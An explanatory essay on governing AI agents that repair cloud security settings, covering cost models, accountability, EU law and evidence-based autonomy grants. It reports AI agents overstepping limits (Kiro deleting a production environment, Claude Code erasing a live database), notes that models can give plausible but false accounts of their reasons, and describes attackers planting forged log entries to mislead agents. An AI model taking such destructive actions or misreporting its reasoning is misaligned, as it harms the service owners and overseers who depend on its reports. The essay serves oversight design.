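Suppose a payment service's key has appeared in a public file, and the logs show that both the service and a stranger are using it. The agent can cut off the stranger's access without stopping payments.

For narrow containment, the tool could restrict the key to the payment service's own network addresses and to the kinds of request the service normally makes. A list of allowed addresses is more useful than a list of blocked ones because the payment service probably has only a few addresses, while an intruder can easily add more. In Datadog's *tales from the cloud trenches*, requests with one leaked AWS key came from five addresses within 150 minutes.

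This will stop a backup copy of the service from making payments if it runs from an address nobody recorded. It also won't stop the intruder if they have broken into the payment service's own machines, because their requests will come from an allowed address. In Riley's account, the attackers' traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses.

The company can avoid giving the agent general permission to edit policies by using a small separate program that only applies one prewritten restriction. The agent can trigger that program but can't change the restriction.

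The attack that Brucato and Clark investigated shows how little time there may be. The stolen keys belonged to an identity that the victim had probably created to run automated AI jobs, so disabling them might have interrupted real work. The attack went as follows:

1. The intruder used the keys to look around the account.
2. They replaced the code of an existing small program that ran with administrator rights.
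3. The altered program created a new key for an administrator, eight minutes after the original theft.
4. The intruder took over more identities, 19 in all, including a new one called "backdoor-admin".

An agent could have blocked the second step by removing the stolen identity's permission to change code. Jobs that only run code could have continued, although the intruder could still have read much of the account. After eight minutes, even disabling the stolen keys would have done little to stop the intruder, who already had another way in. The repair therefore has to include a search for every key and identity the intruder created. A person should review that work, since deleting the wrong identity could cause a second outage.

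### Comparing the cost of acting and waiting

A rough calculation can show whether to act at once or wait for a reviewer. Let:

- *p* be the chance that the proposed action is wrong
- *H* be the harm if it is wrong
- *d* be the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches
- *q* be the chance of an attack in each hour of waiting
- *t* be the number of hours spent waiting
- *L* be the loss from an attack
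- *c* be the cost of the review

If the agent acts at once, the expected cost is *p* × *H*. If it waits, the reviewer misses some wrong actions, an attack may come first, and the review itself costs money. The expected cost is then (1 − *d*) × *p* × *H* + *q* × *t* × *L* + *c*. Subtracting the harm that both options share leaves a simple rule. Acting at once is better when

*d* × *p* × *H* < *q* × *t* × *L* + *c*.

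The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is the loss from getting the review. The rule assumes that correct actions end the danger and that the reviewer never rejects them.

In an invented example, an action has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would cost $200,000. The chance of attack is 0.1% an hour, and an attack would cost $500,000. The wait for review is four hours, and the review costs $50. The right side is 0.001 × 4 × $500,000 + $50 = $2,050.

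If the reviewer catches 80% of wrong actions, the left side is 0.8 × 0.02 × $200,000 = $3,200, so the agent should wait. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, the rate at which testers refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, the left side is $544, so the agent should act, even though the action and the threat are the same. The decision changes at a catch rate of about 51%, so a company needs to measure how many wrong actions its reviewers catch before it relies on them.

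A faster answer can be as valuable as a better reviewer. With these numbers, the weaker reviewer is still worth consulting if the answer comes within about 59 minutes, and the better one if it comes within 6.3 hours.

The same method shows why containment is attractive. Suppose the agent can apply a restriction that also has a 2% chance of being wrong but would then cost only $5,000, and that cuts the hourly chance of attack to 0.01%. A person reviews the lasting repair four hours later. The expected costs are:

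| Choice | Reviewer catches 80% | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Make the repair at once | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Wait for review | $2,850 | $5,506 |
| Contain at once, then review the repair | $1,150 | $3,806 |

Containment is the best option with either reviewer, though only narrowly with the weaker one. It would lose its advantage if the restriction often broke services or barely slowed attackers.

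### Where the calculation fails

Companies rarely know the probabilities. If the hourly chance of attack could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, the right side of the rule runs from $250 to about $20,000, so either acting or waiting could be correct for the better reviewer. It is more useful to find the probability at which the decision changes, which here is about 0.16% an hour, or one attack every 26 days. The chance is surely higher than that for a key posted on GitHub today, but probably lower for a broad access policy on an identity that no intruder controls, so repairing the policy can wait.

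Multiplying *q* by *t* is also accurate only when the result is small. If a fresh key has a 50% chance of being attacked each hour, multiplying by four hours gives 200%, which is impossible. Assuming the chance stays the same each hour, the correct probability is 1 − (1 − 0.5)^4, or about 94%. Waiting would then cost around $469,000. Disabling the key would cost less, even if it were certain to lose $200,000 in payments.

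An attacker can also make a wrong action more likely. A company might calculate that only 2% of its agent's past actions were wrong, but that rate comes from ordinary findings. The rate may be far higher when someone deliberately provokes a response, which is also when the situation looks most urgent.

An average cost can hide a rare catastrophe. If a wrong action cost $10,000 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and about $190 million in the remaining one, its average cost would be about $200,000. A company that could not survive the large loss should not let the agent take that action alone, whatever the average. The average loss from an attack can also hide a catastrophe, for example if a leaked key opens every customer record.

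The calculation also treats each action separately, but an agent may make the same mistake thousands of times. Suppose it closes 1,000 buckets, and each closure has a 2% chance of being a mistake that costs $200,000. If the errors are independent, about 20 closures will be wrong, costing around $4 million. If they all depend on one assumption, there is a 98% chance of no loss and a 2% chance of losing $200 million. The average loss is $4 million either way, but few companies would consider the risks equal.

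Shared errors make an early check much more valuable, because catching the mistake in the first bucket can prevent the other 999. Even an agent with permission to act alone should therefore roll out its changes in stages. After two global outages, Cloudflare began a programme called "Fail Small". But working in stages slows the response to an attacker who reaches hundreds of exposed buckets at once, so a company should allow larger stages for narrow containment than for lasting repairs.

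## Accountability and where it goes missing

Even an agent with narrow permissions and careful tests will sometimes break something. Being accountable for an outcome means having to explain the decisions behind it to people who can question them, and accept the consequences if the explanation is poor. An AI tool can produce an explanation, but it can't accept consequences, so a company that switches a tool off after an accident still has to find out who let it work that way.

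### Four notions that people confuse

People easily confuse accountability with causing an outcome, being legally liable for it, or being able to trace it. Suppose an agent makes a public storage bucket private, and the pictures on the company's website disappear for a morning.

| Notion | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | What brought the outcome about | The agent's change, and the lack of any record of the owner's intent |
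| Traceability | Whether records connect the outcome to an action and an identity | The log shows which identity changed the setting, and when |
| Legal liability | Who must pay or face a penalty under a law or contract | Possibly the company, if it promised an advertiser that the pages would work |
| Accountability | Who has to answer for the outcome | The manager who let the agent close buckets without asking their owners |

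A company can keep a perfect log without making anyone answer for what it shows. If it pays the advertiser without asking anyone inside the company to explain what went wrong, the same thing will probably happen again.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called accountability "answerability" and in 1996 described four barriers to it in computing. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) summarises them as the large number of people who contribute to a system, software bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. All four are relevant to AI agents.

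### The Cost Explorer interruption

AWS Cost Explorer shows customers what they spend on cloud services. In mid-December 2025 it stopped working in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported on the interruption in February 2026, and Amazon disputed the report the next day.

Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The agent had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and the engineer did not need a second person's approval. Changes made with Kiro normally need two people's approval, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*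 (2026).

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". An engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The interruption affected a single service in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon added that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

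These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon called AI's involvement "a coincidence", which accepts that AI was involved, and did not deny in its published reply that Kiro deleted the environment. GeekWire points out that the newspaper's original story already included Amazon's explanation about permissions.

They also disagree about a second incident, which the newspaper linked to another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is at least partly about which division had the problem.

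Outsiders can't confirm the details because the newspaper relied on unnamed employees, Amazon has a reason to defend Kiro, which it sells, and the internal review of the interruption is not public.

### Why both accounts can be true

If the newspaper's account is accurate, "user error" and "AI error" each describe only half of the cause, because the interruption required both Kiro's choice to delete and permissions that allowed it. AWS would have refused the deletion if the permissions had been narrower, and the excessive permissions would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a less drastic action.

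Amazon is right that a person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but a permission is more dangerous when its holder is more likely to misuse it. The Verge's reporter guesses that an engineer would scrap and rebuild something only in dire circumstances. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but this means little unless somebody has compared the rates.

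The two accounts point to different people. If the permissions were the problem, whoever granted and reviewed the role should answer. If Kiro's choice was the problem, the question is who let an agent work in production without a second approval, and why the agent preferred deletion. Since both probably contributed, several people should answer for different parts:

| Person | What they controlled | What they should answer for |
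|---|---|---|
| The engineer using Kiro | The task, and how closely to watch it | Letting the agent work without intervention |
| Whoever managed the role | What the role could do | Permissions broader than the job needed |
| Whoever set the approval rules | Which changes needed a second person | A route into production that skipped the second approval |
| The team that builds Kiro | How the agent chooses and presents actions | An agent that chose to delete a working environment |
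| Senior managers | How fast the company adopted the tool | Whether safeguards kept up |

The last row matters because Amazon's leaders wanted 80% of its developers to use AI tools such as Kiro every week and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Such a target makes unattended use of agents more common, even though it doesn't require it, so whoever sets it should also check that the safeguards are ready.

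Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. This criticism is only partly fair, because companies often add safeguards after ordinary human mistakes. But the missing safeguard was a company rule, which a single engineer could not have imposed on everyone else.

The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers access by agents. A colleague could approve an engineer's access in the morning, and an agent could then use it all day without anyone reviewing what it deletes.

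### When one person controls everything

Accountability is simplest when one person makes all the decisions. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It erased the live system, including a database with years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support, then wrote publicly that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

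Grigorev set up the laptop, chose how much freedom to give the agent, and owned the website. In a company, different people usually have those roles, and sometimes none of them is held accountable.

### An agent that uses an engineer's identity

AWS employees said the company treated AI tools as part of the person using them, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*. If an agent works under an engineer's login, the cloud provider's log may show only that the engineer deleted something. An investigator then can't tell whether the engineer typed the command, approved it, or didn't know about it. The engineer may take the blame for an action they never saw, or blame the agent for their own mistake.

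Giving an agent a separate identity keeps its permissions narrow and also restores accountability, provided that the log names the person who started each task. When an automatic alert starts the task, the log should identify the policy that allowed the agent to respond and the person who owns that policy.

Giving the agent a separate identity also makes it easier to end an inquiry by blaming the agent. The company therefore needs a named person who is accountable for each grant of autonomy, even when the agent has its own identity.

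### An approver who could not judge the change

If an engineer approves closing a public bucket without knowing who uses it, the record still suggests that they accepted the risk.

One remedy is to let approvers answer "I can't judge this" as well as "approve" or "reject". The software would then send the request to someone who can judge it, and the company would count how often this happens. Frequent use would suggest that the approval step is badly designed, and the person in charge of the step should be accountable for that.

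The company should also save exactly what the approver saw. If the request left out the bucket's contents, an investigator can see that the omission came before the approval. Without a copy of the request, people who already know the outcome will tend to assume the danger was obvious.

### Permissions that outlast the person who set them

In its explanation, Amazon did not say who gave the role "broader permissions than expected", or when. In many companies, it would have been someone who set the role up years ago and has since left. Old access is common, as Truffle Security found with leaked keys.

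A current employee should own every role and key that an agent can use. When that employee leaves or changes jobs, a successor should review the permissions and accept them in writing. If nobody accepts them, the question should go to the manager of the team that benefits.

Permissions should also expire unless the owner renews them, but automatic expiry can break a live service. A company could let an agent's permissions expire automatically, since this usually means some repairs wait for a person. For a payment service's access key, the software should instead warn the owner well in advance and then alert a manager.

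### Records that show the action but not the reason

A cloud log typically shows which identity changed which setting and when, but not why. If an agent closed a bucket because a forged log entry made the files look like customer records, the log of the change would look the same as it would for a correct repair.

Asking the agent for its reason is not enough, because a model can produce a convincing account that doesn't match what led to the action. The company should record the material from which an investigator can work out the reason:

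- the finding, and the files, logs and tickets that the agent read
- the agent's standing instructions and the version of the model
- every tool call, including failed ones, and its result
- the policy or approval that allowed the action

Another program should store these records where the agent can't edit them. The records may contain customer data or passwords, so the company also has to remove secrets before saving them and restrict who can read them.

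People can also remove a suspected cause from the record. In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting after a series of outages on its website and app. An internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to a CNBC report that Nolan cites. The deletion may have been a correction, since Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. But anyone who read only the final document would not learn that a colleague had suspected AI, or why someone removed the reference. Keeping earlier drafts of incident reports would preserve this history with little effort.

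### When vendor and customer blame each other

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under what they call "shared responsibility". The provider secures the buildings, machines and underlying software, while the customer manages its own settings and decides who has access. This division is fairly clear when only the customer changes the settings, but less clear when the provider's AI agent changes them, because the setting is the customer's but the provider's product chose the change.

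Amazon's defence of Kiro suggests how a vendor might argue after such a change. An AWS spokesperson told The Decoder that Kiro "puts developers in control" because users configure which actions it can take. By that reasoning, a customer who gives an agent broad permissions is responsible for what it does with them. Amazon was both the vendor and the user in the Cost Explorer case, so no outside customer had to bear the loss, but a company that buys such a tool would be the one blamed for "user error".

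The vendor's argument is partly reasonable, because only the customer knows which buckets matter and can narrow the agent's permissions. But the vendor chooses the model and the default settings, and customers can't inspect how the model reaches its decisions. A vendor would struggle to blame a customer's configuration if the customer had kept a default, such as the Autonomous mode that Microsoft lists for its agent's incident response plans.

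A vendor can also replace the model behind an agent. The permissions the customer granted stay the same, but the agent may start to choose different repairs. If the new model causes an outage, the vendor and the customer can each plausibly say that the other should have tested it.

The remedy is to settle these questions in the contract. A customer should look for terms on:

- **Automated changes:** who bears the cost if the agent acts within its permissions but against its documentation.
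- **Updates:** how much notice the vendor gives before changing the model or a default setting.
- **Evidence:** how quickly the vendor must hand over its records of what the agent read and did.
- **Limits on liability:** the most the vendor would pay.

The limit on liability often determines how much the contract's other promises are worth. Software contracts commonly tie this limit to the fees the customer has paid. Suppose a company pays $20,000 a year for an agent, and the contract caps damages at one year's fees. If a wrong repair costs the company $200,000, it can recover at most a tenth of its loss, even if the vendor accepts all the blame.

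Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small one usually has to accept the standard contract. It should therefore assume it will bear almost the whole cost of a wrong repair, and set the agent's permissions accordingly.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation and harms the person.

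One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of an important water level, and operators who thought there was too much water shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. News reports blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that designers had left them without the right information and managers had ignored a recurring fault.

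Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the aircraft's nose when they needed to lower it. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, where they mainly monitored the controls. The two at the controls couldn't feel each other's stick movements. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, even though Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other aircraft.

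In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame fell on the manufacturer, not the operators. The operators had no way to see the malfunction. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already spent months on the causes. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a well-publicised accident. A company can reduce the risk by preserving the records and waiting for the investigation before it says who was at fault.

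The engineer in the Cost Explorer case partly fits the description. The "user error" explanation protected Kiro's reputation, and the engineer probably did not write the approval rules. But if the newspaper's account is right, the engineer had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because the engineer could have watched the agent or asked it to propose changes before making them. Amazon also did not publicly name the engineer.

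Elish's cases show how blame can fall on the nearest person, but a few famous accidents can't show how often this happens. Someone who ignored a clear warning could also abuse the idea by claiming to be a "moral crumple zone". The useful test is what the person could have known and changed at the time.

### Whether a signature makes someone accountable

Many companies treat a recorded approval as the answer to the problem of accountability. Their reasoning is roughly this:

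1. A named person approved the change.
2. Anyone who approves a change accepts responsibility for its consequences.
3. The named person must therefore answer for the consequences.

The second step is true only if the person had a fair chance to find the error and the power to refuse. One engineer might spend twenty minutes on a single well-documented repair, while another must clear 200 requests in a shift. Their signatures look identical in the log. The first engineer should answer for a bad judgement, while the second should answer for signing without reading, and perhaps for not complaining. But in the second case, the manager who created the queue should answer for most of the harm.

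Requiring a signature probably makes people take more care over a decision, if they have time to. It also gives investigators someone to ask. But signing doesn't make someone responsible for facts that the company kept from them.

Aviation is a stronger precedent. American rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and give the pilot final authority over its operation. Elish objects that automation has spread control among more people while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. Still, a captain has years of training and can refuse to take off, whereas an engineer who can't delay a repair without missing a deadline is held responsible without comparable authority.

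A signature works better when it covers a specific statement that the signer can check. When a repair narrows a broad access policy, the team that runs the program could confirm in writing that no yearly job needs the permissions being removed, and a security engineer could confirm that the new policy removes nothing else. If a yearly job then fails, it is clear whose statement was wrong. Too many signatures would recreate the problem of many hands, so one person still has to answer for the repair as a whole.

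### Whether the AI Act's oversight rule applies

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and the organisations using them must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Whether this covers a tool that repairs cloud settings depends on how the Act classifies the tool:

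1. The oversight rule applies only to high-risk systems.
2. AI used in critical infrastructure, including critical digital infrastructure, is high-risk if it is a "safety component".
3. Components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, according to the explanatory text in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*.
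4. A tool that only finds and repairs insecure settings is therefore probably outside the rule.

The word "solely" makes some tools hard to classify. Microsoft's agent, for instance, both responds to security alerts and restarts slow services. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency or automation. But it counts an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

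An agent that manages the cloud account behind a city's water supply could disable an access key and cause engineers to lose control of the pumps. The agent's purpose may be cybersecurity, but its failure could endanger people. The exemption for cybersecurity is in a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but does not override its articles. A lawyer could argue either side of whether the exemption applies, so the operator would be wise to prepare for the oversight rule.

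There is time to prepare because the July amendment moved the start date for high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. The date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. A system on the market before its date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

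Companies that provide or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, even when the tools are not high-risk. The amended text does not require them to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of understanding.

### Security laws that already apply to managers

European security law applies more directly to these tools because it regulates how an organisation protects its systems, whether a person or an agent changes the settings. The European Union's NIS2 directive covers "essential and important entities" in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. Their management bodies must approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures, oversee them and take training. EU countries must also make it possible to hold those bodies liable for breaches of the rules.

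An agent that changes access permissions is part of how the company manages security risk, so the limits on its autonomy belong among the measures that management approves and oversees. Managers don't have to approve every repair. The directive also requires companies to consider the security practices of their direct suppliers, which would include the agent's vendor.

If an essential entity ignores earlier orders and misses a final deadline, the authorities can seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from managing it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the exact form of managers' liability depends on national law. NIS2 does not define "management body", but Irish government guidance takes it to mean the people who effectively run the organisation, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. An engineer who clicks "Approve" would rarely qualify. In this respect, the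 directive works against the moral crumple zone by placing the duty on people who can change the approval rules.

The European Union's (2022) Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 5, a firm's management body is ultimately responsible for managing the risks of its computer systems. A firm that buys technology services from an outside provider remains fully responsible for meeting its duties under the law. A bank could sue the vendor of a faulty agent, but it would still have to answer to its regulator for its own compliance.

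Official advice on AI is less strict than these laws but has similar implications. Following the NCSC's advice on prompt injection requires someone to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and the company should record who made that decision.

NIS2 also gives companies a practical reason to record why an agent acted. Suppose an electricity supplier's agent disables an access key and severely disrupts the supplier's operations. The supplier must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident, and a fuller notification with an initial assessment within 72 hours. A final report, due a month after that notification, must include the likely root cause. If the supplier's records show only that the agent disabled the key at 2:14 a.m., its staff will have to guess why it did so.

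## Granting, widening and withdrawing autonomy

A manager can answer for an agent's repairs only if somebody recorded what the agent may do and why. A grant of autonomy is a recorded decision to let one agent perform one kind of action on named resources, with a stated amount of human involvement, until a stated date. For example, a company might let an agent make public buckets private in its staging account, without approval, until 31 March. This grant doesn't cover production or access policies, and from 1 April the agent needs approval again.

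The evidence for granting a tool autonomy should come from the company's own systems. A vendor's demonstration won't include their oddities, such as a live website that loads its images from a development account. *Trust, Then Autonomy*, a framework presented at a security conference in May 2026, argues that customers grant a tool autonomy as evidence builds up and cannot buy it as a feature.

### How many organisations have a policy

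Many security teams use AI without a policy. The SANS Institute, a security training company, surveyed 536 security and IT staff for *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026). It found that 41% of their organisations use generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, while 39% use it informally with no policy. Another 13% want to use it but don't yet.

These figures cover every security use of generative AI, including asking a chatbot to explain a log, so they don't show how many companies have rules for agents that change settings. SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors, including Microsoft, Google and Wiz, which sell security products.

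Few teams collect the evidence they would need to judge whether an AI tool is reliable enough to be granted autonomy. Only 17% formally track how often their AI raises false alarms, and 25% track the share of real threats it catches. Yet about two-thirds said that AI guidance had misled their team at least once in the past year.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, published the Security Autonomy Matrix in August 2026 as a place to record these decisions. It is a table with one row for each security workflow in which an AI tool's mistakes could be costly or hard to reverse. The summary on the SANS Institute website describes five levels of autonomy:

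| Level | What the AI does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | All the work |
| Advisory | Recommends an action | Carries it out |
| Supervised | Performs the action | Approves it first |
| Conditional | Acts alone within set limits | Handles exceptions |
| Independent | Acts alone | Audits the actions afterwards |

Zeltser considers the step from Supervised to Conditional the biggest increase in authority, because the tool can then act without a person approving each action. Several older scales do not mark that step clearly.

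Each row records five decisions:

- **Autonomy:** the level for each kind of action in the workflow. Zeltser uses five kinds: read, write, send, spend and delete.
- **Accountable person:** who answers for the AI's actions and decides whether to renew, raise or lower its autonomy.
- **Gate:** where a person can approve an action, stop it or undo it.
- **Residual risk:** the harm that could still happen, and the safeguard that limits it.
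- **Reevaluation trigger:** the events that reopen the decision, and the date when the row expires.

Zeltser's main example is an agent that removes phishing emails from employees' mailboxes. It may read mail on its own, but a person approves each permanent deletion. If the company quarantines suspicious emails instead of deleting them, the agent can handle routine removals alone, because an administrator can restore a legitimate message. The company might withdraw that autonomy if the agent removes two legitimate messages in a quarter.

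Expiry is the most useful part of the design. When a row expires, any action above Supervised drops to Supervised until the accountable person renews the row. If everybody forgets a grant, the agent starts asking for approval again, which somebody will notice. This fallback is risky for urgent containment, because a stolen key would stay usable while the agent waited for an engineer to wake up and approve the action. A company should renew those grants well before they expire.

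For cloud repairs, the matrix needs a separate level for permission changes. Zeltser counts granting a permission as an ordinary write because the agent can later remove the permission, but by then the agent may have removed its own limits.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has made *n* repairs with no known failure. If each repair fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is small when *p* is high and *n* is large, so a long clean record is evidence against a high failure rate.

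The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains possible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people.

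| Clean repairs in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use the first row to criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. An agent that failed a quarter of the time would still pass that test about once in 18 attempts. Ten repairs are therefore too few to tell a good agent from a poor one, though this doesn't mean that the next repair has a 26% chance of failing.

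A company needs about 3,000 repairs without a failure to show that a tool's failure rate is below 0.1%. At 20 repairs of one kind each week, that would take almost three years, and the vendor would probably replace the model several times before then. Even at a rate of 0.1%, about ten in 10,000 repairs would fail.

### Failures that the record misses

The 3/*n* rule covers only failures that somebody would notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm, and how many patients it followed for how long. The same questions apply to repairs. If people or tests notice only a share *s* of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/(*ns*). After 3,000 repairs with no reported failures, the true rate could be as high as 0.2% if half of all failures go unnoticed. A month without complaints after a tool narrows an access policy is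 no evidence that a yearly job will still work if the job didn't run that month, because nobody could have noticed the failure yet and *s* is zero.

Human review can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose an agent proposes 100 repairs, a reviewer rejects four bad ones, and the other 96 work. A log of completed repairs shows 96 successes and no failures, but without the reviewer four would have failed. Taneja and Weber point out that such a log measures the failure rate with review, while the company needs to know the rate without it. Counting rejected and corrected proposals as failures partly fixes this, but the count still doesn't include errors the reviewer missed.

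The paper's own rule for widening autonomy has another flaw. An agent gains autonomy after a set number of clean approvals in a row, and each rejection resets the count to zero. By the paper's calculation, an agent with a 5% failure rate would need 392 approvals on average to reach a run of 59. The paper presents this as what it takes to earn autonomy, but it also means that an agent exactly at the limit will eventually pass. By the same formula, an agent that fails 10% of the time would pass after about 5,000 approvals. The 95% confidence applies only to a single run of 59, so it no longer holds if the agent can keep trying.

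A company can avoid this by setting the number of repairs in advance and counting every failure. Even with one failure in *n* repairs, it can put an upper limit of about 4.7/*n* on the failure rate, so an agent that fails once in 1,000 repairs probably has a failure rate below 0.5%.

Repairs may not be independent tests either. If 300 buckets came from the same template, successfully closing them all is closer to passing one test than 300. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) adds that when several safety layers use the same language model, one fault in the model can make them all fail. An agent's repairs therefore need a check that uses a different model or, better, no model.

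### "It has behaved well, so it may do more"

The usual argument for widening an agent's autonomy is that it has behaved well so far and will probably continue to. This has some merit, since companies promote employees on similar grounds and a record from real work is better evidence than a vendor's promise. But widening autonomy can mean allowing the same repair with less supervision, or allowing a different and more powerful repair. A good record of closing public storage buckets supports the first, but it is very little evidence that the agent can safely edit access policies.

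Even for the same repair, the argument can fail in four ways.

An agent can change after it is granted autonomy. New instructions, tools or stored memories can alter its choice of repairs as much as a new model can. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes that each grant list the changes under which it remains in force, and that any other change suspend it. This rule is strict for an agent that saves notes after every incident, because such an agent changes constantly. A practical compromise is to ignore new notes about past alerts but review the grant when the agent gets a new model, tool or standing instruction. The company can then replay a few hundred old findings through the new version in a test account, which takes hours instead of years.

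**Conditions may differ from those already tested.** Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that a test predicts behaviour in use only if its inputs resemble those the system will meet. An agent that has closed 300 public storage buckets in a well-organised account has not shown that it can handle an account the company acquired last week. The task can change too. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that moves from testing code to releasing it. Its model and tools stay the same, but its mistakes now reach customers.

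**Rare harms may not have appeared yet.** If one repair in 5,000 would expose every customer record, an agent has a 94% chance of making 300 repairs without this happening. A company therefore has to rely on permissions that make the worst outcomes impossible.

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future cases resemble past ones. An attacker who plants false evidence in a log looks for a case that the agent gets wrong, so a thousand days without an incident are weak evidence that the agent would withstand an attack.

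Deliberate attacks by the company's own testers are much more informative than ordinary use. Kaur gives an invented example of a test that breaks an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If one such attack fails, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure to get the same evidence, if the unsafe system fails once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one half as often. Nobody knows the real percentages for cloud agents, but a week of skilled attacks probably provides more evidence about safety than another quarter without incidents.

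Zhang and Zhang conclude that every grant of autonomy needs a ceiling. A good record can earn the agent more freedom below the ceiling, but only a new decision by a person can change the ceiling. They prove that the agent can't exceed it if an outside program checks every action and the agent can't alter that program. The proof is about a formal model, so a real system is only as safe as its checking program.

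### Schemes that withdraw autonomy automatically

Several groups have designed software that grants autonomy based on evidence and withdraws it when the evidence weakens. They have tested the parts of these systems much more than the complete systems.

*Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended. An agent reaches a level for one class of task when its measurements meet a target, called an evidence gate, and drops to a lower level automatically if they worsen. For instance, before agents can build on each other's work, at least 95% of the tasks they mark as complete should have independent proof.

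Khan and Kumar K S used 45 work sessions by one developer to measure how far current practice is from that target. Only 42% of the tasks that an agent marked complete after editing code had been followed by any check. The true share may be higher, because the prototype could not detect tests that the developer ran outside the agent. But it also counted failed checks as proof, which makes the agent's record look better than it was. The researchers built the record-keeping but not the part that would grant or withdraw autonomy.

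*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* treats whether evidence is valid and whether it still applies as separate questions. Suppose an agent passed its tests when a company had 50 storage buckets, each with a recorded owner. After a merger, the company has 900, and most have no known owner. The test results are still valid, but the agent now works under different conditions, so the paper's scheme would reduce the agent's autonomy until new evidence arrived.

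The scheme also deals with actions already in a queue. Each approval carries the version number of the agent's authority at the time it was issued. If the agent loses autonomy before the action runs, the number changes and a gateway rejects the old approval. The paper tests this, along with the loss and recovery of authority, in simulated financial trading. The software worked as intended, but the tests don't show that it would prevent harm in a cloud account. The scheme can only respond to changes that somebody has arranged to detect.

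In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) make it harder for an agent to gain autonomy than to lose it. An agent is promoted in a skill only if people rarely have to correct it and a person authorises the promotion, but it is demoted automatically when corrections increase. This asymmetry is sensible because an unnecessary demotion usually wastes some time, while an unjustified promotion can cause an outage. They also warn that few corrections may mean the reviewer is careless, and recommend planting errors to check whether the reviewer catches them.

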